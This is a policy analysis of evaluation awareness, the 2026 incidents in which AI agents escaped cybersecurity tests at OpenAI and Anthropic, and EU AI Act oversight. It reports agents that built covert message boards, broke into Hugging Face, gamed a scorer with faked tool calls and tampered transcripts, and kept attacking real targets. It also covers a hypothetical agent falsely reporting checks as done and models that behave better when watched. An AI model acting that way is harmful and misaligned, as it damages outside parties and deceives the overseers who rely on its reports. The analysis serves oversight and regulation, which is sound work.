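A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and even a model that believes it can behave no differently. Anthropic wants its models to behave the same whether or not they think they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation invariance. The company's written principles for Claude allow the model to say that it suspects a test, but advise it to behave as if the consequences may be real.

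Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring whether test awareness affects what a model does. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the internal readouts linked test awareness to a substantive choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) gives figures of 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema criticises the company for saying almost nothing about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The criticism seems fair, because readers cannot correct the other results for test awareness without knowing its effect.

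A model's belief that it is being tested could make its behavior better or worse. The 2025 anti-scheming study found causal evidence that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were in a test than when they did not. But a model that thinks its environment is simulated may also take risks it would otherwise avoid. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, staff had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, although it was actually connected to real systems.

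This uncertainty affects how to interpret the improvement since Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test that the Institute reported on 4 August 2026. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether to credit better training or greater test awareness. The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent in the sandbox test could reflect either or both.

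Testers have several ways to respond:

- **More realistic tests.** They can copy the files, tools and untidiness of real work. This removes obvious clues, though a capable model may notice subtler ones.
- **Comparing runs.** They can compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not. The comparison is only suggestive, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also be the ones that tempt the model least.
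- **Changing the belief.** They can weaken the internal pattern associated with test awareness and repeat the run. If misconduct rises, awareness was probably holding it down. However, the change may also disturb other parts of the model's behaviour.
- **Checking against real use.** They can see whether misconduct is more common in records of everyday work than in tests.

None of these four reliably estimates u for a model that is almost always suspicious. But a laboratory that used all four and got consistent results would have a much stronger case than one with a low score from a single test.

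### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of hidden misalignment. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour generally, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in certain situations. The company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe pervasive misalignment it does not know about. It bases this judgement on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests.

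The report calls catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" by safeguards, compared with "likely" for known or context-dependent misalignment. The argument therefore relies most on alignment evidence in the case where a deceptive model would have the strongest reason to corrupt that evidence. Anthropic lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

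Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed this argument in October. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. Anthropic will therefore need better evidence about a more capable model's aims, or stronger safeguards, to support the same rating. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

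In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low" because the cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. It kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed.

METR's reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and could not rerun Anthropic's tests or search its records for cases it had missed. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor edits that did not change METR's conclusions.

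METR has since gained better access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, with company hardware and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. These evaluators could check whether a withheld example is typical, which the October reviewers could not do.

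### How alignment tests meet the four conditions

Alignment tests have the same broad scope as dangerous-capability evaluations, including internal use. But they test the model, so a good result does not cover the software company's agent, which has its own instructions and hourly target. The company could run the four-version test above on its finished agent, and conformity assessment would be a good time to do this.

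These are the only tests designed to elicit deception itself. A confirmed positive result is strong evidence of deception, especially if the behaviour recurs in matched versions of a task. A negative result becomes weaker evidence if newer generations of models suspect more often that they are being tested.

Access varies widely. The laboratory can use all five methods. Outside evaluators have sometimes had nearly as much access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and a range of non-public information. The software company can stage scenarios and read its own logs, but it usually cannot inspect activations. The benefits agency has the ticks, the summaries and whatever logs it has negotiated access to.

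Developers and auditors can run staged tests and audits before a model is used internally, and Anthropic's risk report describes a review at that stage. Records of real use come later, when harm may already have happened. That delay is acceptable for a skipped medical check that someone can put right. But if an agent tries to copy itself to outside servers, a monitor has to raise the alarm during the attempt, because reviewers who read 50 sessions a week would find it too late.

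## The 2026 test escapes and what noticed them

Between April and July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations. The companies were mostly running cybersecurity evaluations, with some safeguards switched off to measure how well the models could attack computers. Both companies later published accounts with dates, which show who discovered each incident and how long the discovery took.

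### OpenAI's missed warnings

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble back to training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it on an internal server that was only supposed to supply software packages. Other agents found such notes and replied, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, where they used strangers' leaked credentials to create files on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

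On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed, and on 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the weakness and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

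The agents built a new board the next day, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July about other activity inside OpenAI led staff to files the agents had stored, including Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, 69 days after the first note, OpenAI concluded that its own models were probably responsible.

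OpenAI therefore had evidence of unauthorised internet access about six weeks before the break-in. The behaviour had appeared without special effort to elicit it, and staff had enough access to see it. But the people who saw it either did not recognise its importance or did not stop the tests.

OpenAI says that the monitor it now uses to read agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made this estimate knowing what to look for. An earlier alert would have achieved little if staff had again let the run continue. A new rule addresses this problem more directly. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

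### What the outside investigators found

Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

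Many of these agents had an impossible task. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents looked for a general way to trick the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They already knew how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. The scorer did not read transcripts, so an agent could have submitted its answer and received full marks. Someone who looked only at the scores could have mistaken cheating for skill.

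At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts the investigators examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command while running another. Wijk and colleagues found only small trials of this technique. In the reasoning they saw, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer and never mentioned fooling people. This still fits the wider definition of scheming, because the agents were hiding an unauthorised aim from part of their supervision system.

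OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two accounts may concern different records.

The investigation had considerable limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. It did not cover the May training runs, OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's handling of the incident. The investigators could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say it made no important redactions beyond those they mention.

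They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents using that model had taken part in the attack. They did not notice the model lying but could not rule it out. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did in one week, but it does not explain why earlier warnings had no effect. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of that.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

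OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs and three outside organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that the review had missed.

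In each of the three incidents, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Staff had told Claude it was in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines online.

The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but did not stop.
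- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This fairly describes how Claude got onto the internet, since the connection was open and staff had told the model it was closed. Anthropic also found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. But the explanation is weaker for Opus 4.7, because the faulty connection doesn't account for the model continuing after it recognised a real company. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5 also went further than it should have, whatever it believed about its environment.

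The newest of the three models behaved best. This makes Anthropic cautiously optimistic, but it warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Meta has also said that its models hacked real-world systems during pre-deployment testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Axios mentions this in one sentence, without dates or an explanation of how Meta found out, so the comparison below omits it.

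### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Event in 2026 | Who noticed | How | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents leave their first unauthorised message, 12 May | An OpenAI team, in late May | It saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | About two weeks |
| Agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI server, 26 June | OpenAI's responders, on 5 July | They investigated after the server crashed | 9 days |
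| Agents begin breaking into Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | It detected the intrusion and locked the agents out | About 2 days |
| The same break-in | OpenAI, on 20 July | It followed up a security alert and compared evidence with Hugging Face | 9 days |
| Claude gains unauthorised access in Anthropic's earliest incidents, April | Anthropic, on 24 July | It searched old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | Roughly 12 to 16 weeks |
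| Claude publishes malicious software on a public registry | The registry's automated security system | It removed the software without tracing it to Anthropic | About an hour |

Outsiders made the two fastest discoveries, but neither knew it was dealing with an AI company's test. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, which made the attack conspicuous. Anthropic's incidents involved far fewer runs and fairly basic methods, which may help explain why two of the victims missed them.

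Security alerts, a crashed server and a search of old records helped lead to these discoveries. No published account credits a test score or an alignment test with any of them. OpenAI built a test of its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure only after the incident. In preliminary experiments, that tendency fell to less than 1 percent of its earlier level when the models used the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product. This is encouraging for customers, but tests run without those instructions and software are no safer.

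### Would a larger test have found Anthropic's incidents?

Suppose an evaluator had tried to find Anthropic's incidents by running similar tests or reading a random sample of old ones. The calculation treats every run as independent and equally likely to go wrong:

- rate = 6 ÷ 141,006, or about 0.004 percent
- chance of at least one case in n runs = 1 − (1 − rate)ⁿ

A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 4 percent chance of including a case, and the evaluator would need about 70,000 runs to raise that to 95 percent. Someone would still have to recognise the case in the transcript.

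These figures are only illustrative because the runs were not independent. Four of the six runs involved the same fictional company, whose name matched a real website. If the three incidents count as the independent events, the evaluator would need about 141,000 runs, roughly as many as Anthropic reviewed.

The incidents also depended on the open internet connection. If the environment had been properly closed, a million runs might have produced none. Anthropic has not published how many of the reviewed runs had a live connection. If only 600 did, the incident rate among them would be 1 percent, and about 300 such runs would be enough for a 95 percent chance of at least one incident.

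The rate can be much higher under other conditions. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, 13 runs would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. An evaluator would therefore learn more by finding the conditions that lead to the behaviour than by running the same test many more times. Checking whether the machines were really offline would have taken Anthropic even less effort.

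### What the legal procedures would have shown

Three of the Act's four procedures did not apply to these tests. Neither company would have had to complete an FRIA even if Article 27 had already been in force, because neither was deploying one of the listed high-risk systems. An FRIA would probably also have omitted Hugging Face and its users, because it covers the people the intended use is likely to affect, and a test against fictional targets is meant to affect nobody.

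A voluntary assessment under HUDERIA could have asked who would suffer if the test environment failed. If the assessor had then insisted on proof that the environment was closed, Anthropic might have found the open connection before Claude did. The same question would have been less useful at OpenAI, whose agents escaped through a previously unknown weakness. An assessor there could have reviewed the network rules, found them sensible and approved the test.

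Conformity assessment would not have covered these models either. It also relies on metrics chosen in advance, which would have been a weakness here because agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. An assessor would have needed to compare the scores with records of how the agents got them.

Post-market monitoring did not apply either, although it is the closest to what worked, which was watching real activity and following up on anything odd. Even if the agents had been part of a high-risk system on sale, the provider might have had no serious incident to report under Article 73. The agents took credentials, private code and limited internal data from Hugging Face, which does not clearly amount to any of the harms the article covers.

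Article 55's duties for the most capable models are much more relevant, but whether they applied is disputed. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, which calls for thorough testing with few safeguards. The agents escaped under those conditions, so a test meant to reveal a danger can also create it. The Code's security measures, such as isolated environments, are therefore as important as the tests.

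The Code might also have missed the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI's internal research model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved, according to Wijk and colleagues. The Code requires the full assessment only by the time a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release this one, so the assessment might never have been due. Lighter tests during development could still have covered the model.

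The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches could have helped, depending on when the five days began. If they began on 20 July, OpenAI's public disclosure the next day was well within the deadline. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI also notified the EU under the Act. But if the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own server on 5 July counted as a serious breach, the deadline was 10 July, a day before the break-in at Hugging Face began. A report by then might have led someone to ask why OpenAI had restarted the tests. The AI Office could not have forced the company to stop them, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

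### The Commission's inquiries

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

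Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 14 October that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, she had told the Act's scientific panel that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Commission had convened that meeting to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models", among other subjects. According to Euronews, the experts worried that many incidents may go unreported.

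These requests could reveal what METR and Redwood Research could not examine. The AI Office can ask OpenAI who received the warnings in May and June, what they understood and why the tests continued. It can ask Anthropic how it and Irregular came to disagree about whether the machines were online. The answers would show more about how well the companies can respond to the next warning than another test of the same models would.

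Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing both companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

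If the Commission opens proceedings, an implementing regulation in force since 10 August governs the next steps. It covers the appointment of independent experts, technical access to models, and companies' rights to see the file and respond to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission could eventually impose fines. The companies might object that the incidents happened before its powers began, but the Commission could answer that the underlying duties had applied since August 2025, as Tech Policy Press notes.

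### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

Virkkunen said in October that the EU's existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some lawyers doubt this because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks lawmakers never anticipated agents escaping during tests, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports his reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI's internal research model fits that description well.

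An anonymous Commission official interpreted the Act differently, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce it during testing, but that it would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why the EU would want to act, but not what the Act allows. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check compliance. An agent that accidentally escapes a test and attacks a real company does not fit that definition.

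The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which expressly covers risks from a model's development. That wording would have less purpose if everything before the sale were exempt. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Article 55 argument does not depend on showing that an escaped agent had entered service.

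The exemption may also be weaker for some models than others. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took a smaller part in the Hugging Face attack, is commercially available. If a model was already on the EU market when a test began, a company could not easily describe that test as pre-release research. But Euronews reports that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, a 2025 analysis of the Act's research exceptions, also warns researchers not to assume that their work is always exempt.

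Scannell seems right about ordinary testing, and probably about a research model that never leaves the laboratory. The Commission's argument is stronger when a company has a duty to manage the risks of a model it sells and harms outsiders while testing it. OpenAI's research model doesn't fit either case neatly, because it harmed outsiders but was never meant for sale.

The AI Office could intervene earlier under the Article 55 argument than under the official's reading. The official reads the Act as enforceable only once an escaped model affects the EU market. OpenAI's responders had no evidence of such an effect when they found the takeover of the company's own server on 5 July. The Article 55 argument could cover that warning sign too, so the AI Office could ask about it before agents reached anyone else's systems.

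## Connecting rights assessments with model evaluations

OpenAI staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in but did not act on them in time. Something similar could happen in the benefits case, where the laboratory may know that its model sometimes reports unfinished work as done, while the agency knows which claimants would go without money. The law does little to bring these two pieces of information together.

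### Passing on known faults

The software company has to negotiate for most of the laboratory's test results, and the agency depends on what the company tells it. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that people find it harder to contest an automated decision when several companies each hold part of the data, documentation and expertise. He recommends a new assessment after a material change of model or provider. He also wants regulators, workers and affected communities to have enough information to test the safeguards.

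The European Union has already written a suitable duty to disclose "known limitations and failure modes", but it applies only when another company turns an AI system into a high-risk one, and the original provider can opt out. Lawmakers could extend this duty to the maker of any general-purpose model inside a high-risk system, remove the opt-out, and require the system's provider to tell deployers about relevant faults. Marciniak does not propose this extension, which is an inference from the existing wording.

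The laboratory could comply with a short fault notice. For the model in the benefits agent, it might contain:

- the behaviour: the model reports a skipped step as complete
- the rate: 20 of 1,000 simulated office tasks
- the conditions: long documents and tight targets
- the version tested, and the changes that would make the result out of date.

The software company would add its own results and send the notice to the agency. If the laboratory later replaced the model, a new notice would give the agency a reason to update its FRIA.

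The main weakness is that a duty to disclose known faults gives laboratories a reason not to look for them. Article 55 limits this problem for the most capable models, because their makers have to test them, but the maker of a smaller model could still choose not to look. Laboratories would also object that disclosure might reveal trade secrets or help attackers. That objection justifies withholding instructions for evading a monitor, but not the fact that a model falsely reports its work.

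### Three questions about agents

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the AI Act has no legal definition of an agent because it regulates AI systems regardless of their architecture. Article 27 therefore does not distinguish an agent that can only read claims from one that can also change records or send payments. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the Act rests on an unstated assumption that systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks. An agent that gains a new tool or password after the FRIA may be much riskier than when the agency assessed it.

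The European Commission has sought feedback on its draft FRIA questionnaire, which is an opportunity to add questions about agents. The three questions below are inferences, based partly on *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), which concludes that for high-risk agents, reconstructing who authorised an action becomes a legal obligation.

| Question | Evidence the deployer would attach | Use in the benefits case |
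|---|---|---|
| What can the agent read, change or send, and who approved each permission? | A list of permissions, and the result of trying one that the agent should not have | Shows whether the agent could alter a claim as well as sort it |
| Does a system that the agent cannot edit record its actions, and who checks the record? | A sample comparison of the agent's reports with the record | Exposes false ticks |
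| When did staff last stop the agent in the middle of a task? | The date, the time it took and what happened to unfinished claims | Shows whether the agency can still process claims without the agent |

The evidence column matters most because a deployer could otherwise answer "yes" without supporting the answer. Even with evidence, a successful shutdown test shows only that the controls work and that the agent stopped on that occasion. A model that recognised the test might behave differently later.

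The template can help deployers meet Article 27, but it cannot add duties to it. The questions would therefore have to fit under the existing headings for specific risks, human oversight and the response to harm, which seems possible. Small agencies would need their supplier's help and trained staff to answer them. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International and seven other organisations, warns that the Act's weakened rules on AI literacy could reduce the quality of FRIAs.

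### Assessing rights at the level of the model

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) proposes a method for testing models directly for their effects on human rights, based on the United Nations' principles for business. Evaluators choose tasks likely to threaten rights in a particular context, measure the scope, scale and likelihood of the harm, and then use those measurements to analyse each right.

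This could change how the laboratory interprets results it already has. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 simulated tasks include medical letters in a minority language, and 12 of the 20 false reports come from those tasks. The false-report rate is still 2 percent overall, but it is 6 percent for the tasks with minority-language letters and 1 percent for the rest. Comparing these rates could reveal discrimination, but a laboratory that looked only for deception would have no particular reason to do so.

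Other tests measure what models know about rights. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) presents a benchmark in which models identify violations in realistic scenarios and connect them to the relevant international law. This knowledge is useful if a model advises people about their rights, but it is weak evidence of how an agent will act. For example, the benefits agent could explain the right to social security correctly and still skip a medical file.

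*UDHRBench* (2026) finds that common measures of safety and fairness do not track compliance with codified human rights. It recommends testing safety filters against rights-based criteria as well as toxicity scores. If the finding holds more widely, a company could publish excellent safety results for a model that regularly gives answers contrary to human rights. The paper's suggestions for further work include covering more models and repeating the questions on later versions.

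The main obstacle to all these methods is a lack of context. A laboratory cannot test every possible use, and it may not know, for example, that long medical files are common in disability claims. Once Article 27 applies, evaluators could search the published FRIA summaries in the EU database for the uses that affect the most people or the most vulnerable groups, and build tests around them. This is another inference, and it would work only if the summaries were specific enough, since one that mentioned only "a risk of delay" would not help a tester.

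Hacker and colleagues want to change the law so that systemic risk assessments explicitly cover collective harms and regulators coordinate the different EU regimes. These changes would give laboratories a stronger reason to test for discrimination, but would be hard to achieve while the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

### When monitoring affects rights

Rights analysis can also improve the monitoring that safety work requires. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a detailed log contains the data it is supposed to protect, so the log itself can threaten privacy. If the benefits agency records everything its agent reads, it creates a second copy of thousands of people's medical histories. A laboratory that searches customers' conversations for deception has the same problem.

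Comparing the agent's ticks with opened files could also affect the rights of staff. It could show which case officers approve summaries without reading anything, and managers might use this to discipline them or set higher targets. Marciniak warns that AI tools can bring closer surveillance and more demanding targets, and points to the articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on consulting workers, collective bargaining and fair working conditions.

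The agency could reduce these risks by logging the file number and the time of access, but not the file's contents. It could also consult staff and agree not to use the log to discipline them. Both suggestions are inferences, and the first has a drawback, because reviewers could not tell from the log whether the agent had used a file it opened.

### Article 77 and access to evidence

Rights authorities need technical evidence to investigate a suspected violation. The original Article 77 let them request documents created under the Act but did not specify whom to ask. Under the amended version, they request the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. The amendment also removed the restriction to Annex III systems. IHREC's *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter from Ireland's human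 rights and equality commission, welcomed this wider scope while it was still a proposal.

The same letter objected to making the market surveillance authority a gatekeeper. The networks Equinet and ENNHRI, which together represent more than 60 equality and human rights bodies, raised similar objections in a statement attached to College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). They feared that the authority would delay or filter information, and that independent bodies would depend on its willingness to act. EDRi calls the final version an "indirect cooperation model".

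The new Recital 36 partly addresses this criticism by stating that rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to request information directly from companies. The change will therefore matter most in countries where those powers are weak.

Article 77 does not expressly give rights bodies access to a laboratory's evaluations. But they may be able to reach them by combining it with Article 75(3), in the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke. In the benefits case, this would take four steps:

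1. An equality body suspects that the delays discriminate against women, and asks the market surveillance authority for the agent's documents.
2. The authority investigates the agent but cannot get the laboratory's test results, despite making all appropriate efforts.
3. It sends a reasoned request to the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant.
4. The authority shares that information with the equality body under the Act's confidentiality rules.

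This route is an inference from the two articles, and it could fail at several points. The authority might not open an investigation. The AI Office has to judge whether information is relevant to compliance with the AI Act, which is a different question from whether the agency discriminated. The authority might argue that it cannot pass on material it received from the AI Office. Until December 2027, there is little compliance to investigate for benefits systems.

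If the documents are insufficient, Article 77 also lets the equality body request technical testing, which the authority must organise with the body's "close involvement". IHREC wants that phrase to mean involvement at every stage. It also argues that documents should count as insufficient if rights experts cannot understand them, and that authorities should alert rights bodies before deciding whether anyone has broken the law. These requests are sensible because an equality body would know to compare women's files with men's, and an engineer would know to compare the ticks with the access log.

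### One process or two?

One objection to these links is that loss of control lies outside the purpose of a rights assessment. EDRi says an FRIA should consider matters such as access to services, imbalances of power and people's ability to challenge outcomes, and it fears that organisations will cut this work short by relying on their data protection paperwork. Discussing rogue AI could also cut it short by leaving officials less time for discrimination and redress. EDRi does not make this further argument, but Hacker and colleagues come close when they criticise the Act for overlooking discrimination at scale.

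This objection is a convincing reason not to ask a benefits agency to judge whether a model has hidden long-term aims, because the agency has no means of finding out. It is a much weaker reason not to ask about independent logs, since that question supports redress as well as safety. A claimant may need the same log to prove why a payment came late.

The opposite concern is that a rights assessment without technical evidence gives false assurance. The software company's 99.9 percent accuracy figure would do this if the agency copied it into its FRIA. But *UDHRBench*'s findings suggest that safety evidence can also give false assurance about rights. Adding a laboratory's test results to an FRIA helps only if somebody explains what the tests measured.

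Others favour joint assessment. *EEFA* (2026) scores agents on preserving human control, avoiding harm and not deceiving people. Its criteria include whether an agent stays within its assigned scope, supports human intervention and admits its limitations, all of which matter to both claimants and safety researchers. The two subjects also overlap in law. *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* (Pavlidis, 2026) notes that the Act includes harm to fundamental rights in its definitions of both serious incidents and systemic risk.

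Combined assessments already exist in related areas. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* covers data protection and fundamental rights in one form. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises researchers on combining an FRIA with an ethics assessment. For AI systems built into very large online platforms, the EU's 2026 amendment makes the risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point. The Act's four categories of systemic risk include effects on fundamental rights but do not mention loss of control, so a combined assessment can still miss a risk.

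Timing is a bigger problem for a single process. A laboratory tests its model before most deployers have chosen it, and 200 agencies might later use that model in different ways. One assessment could not cover all those uses in advance, and the agencies should not each have to repeat the laboratory's tests. Separate assessments that share evidence would work better, provided that each assessor has to respond to the other's findings.

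The people who could agree on a format for sharing evidence already meet in the Act's Advisory Forum, where the EU's rights agency, FRA, is a permanent member. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the AI Office briefed the forum on 16 November about AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The forum could advise the Commission to adopt a standard fault notice, though this too is an inference and the forum cannot impose one.

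### The benefits case with a fault notice

Suppose the benefits agency receives the laboratory's fault notice before it starts using the agent in March 2028, and nothing else changes. The agency lists false ticks as a specific risk in its FRIA. It then runs the agent on 50 old claims with long medical attachments and asks the software company for the log of opened files.

If the agent skips the medical check on one in ten such files, the agency should find about five false ticks. Without the notice, it might have tested 50 random claims and would probably have found none. After the pilot, the agency can postpone the launch until separate software adds the ticks. The claimant whose file the agent would have skipped on 9 March then has a much better chance of being paid on time.

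| What the agency wants to know | With the fault notice |
|---|---|
| Does the agent tick checks it has not done? | The pilot will very probably show this |
| Who is most at risk? | People with long medical files, but 50 claims are too few for reliable comparisons between smaller groups |
| Does the agent use the evidence it opens? | Hidden, unless staff compare summaries with the original files |
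| Does the agent behave better during a pilot? | Hidden |
| Does the model have faults the laboratory has not found? | Hidden |

The result could be much weaker if the agent behaved better during the pilot. If it recognised nine in ten of the old claims as a test and completed every check on them, the rate of false ticks would fall to 1 percent, and the agency's chance of finding one would be only about 40 percent. The agency could compensate by continuing to compare ticks with opened files after the launch.

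The agency's result would also help the laboratory, which had measured a rate of 2 percent in simulated office work and could now learn that the rate was about 10 percent on real medical files. But the notice would not help the agency if the model had also concealed its behaviour from the laboratory, because the laboratory would have had nothing to report.
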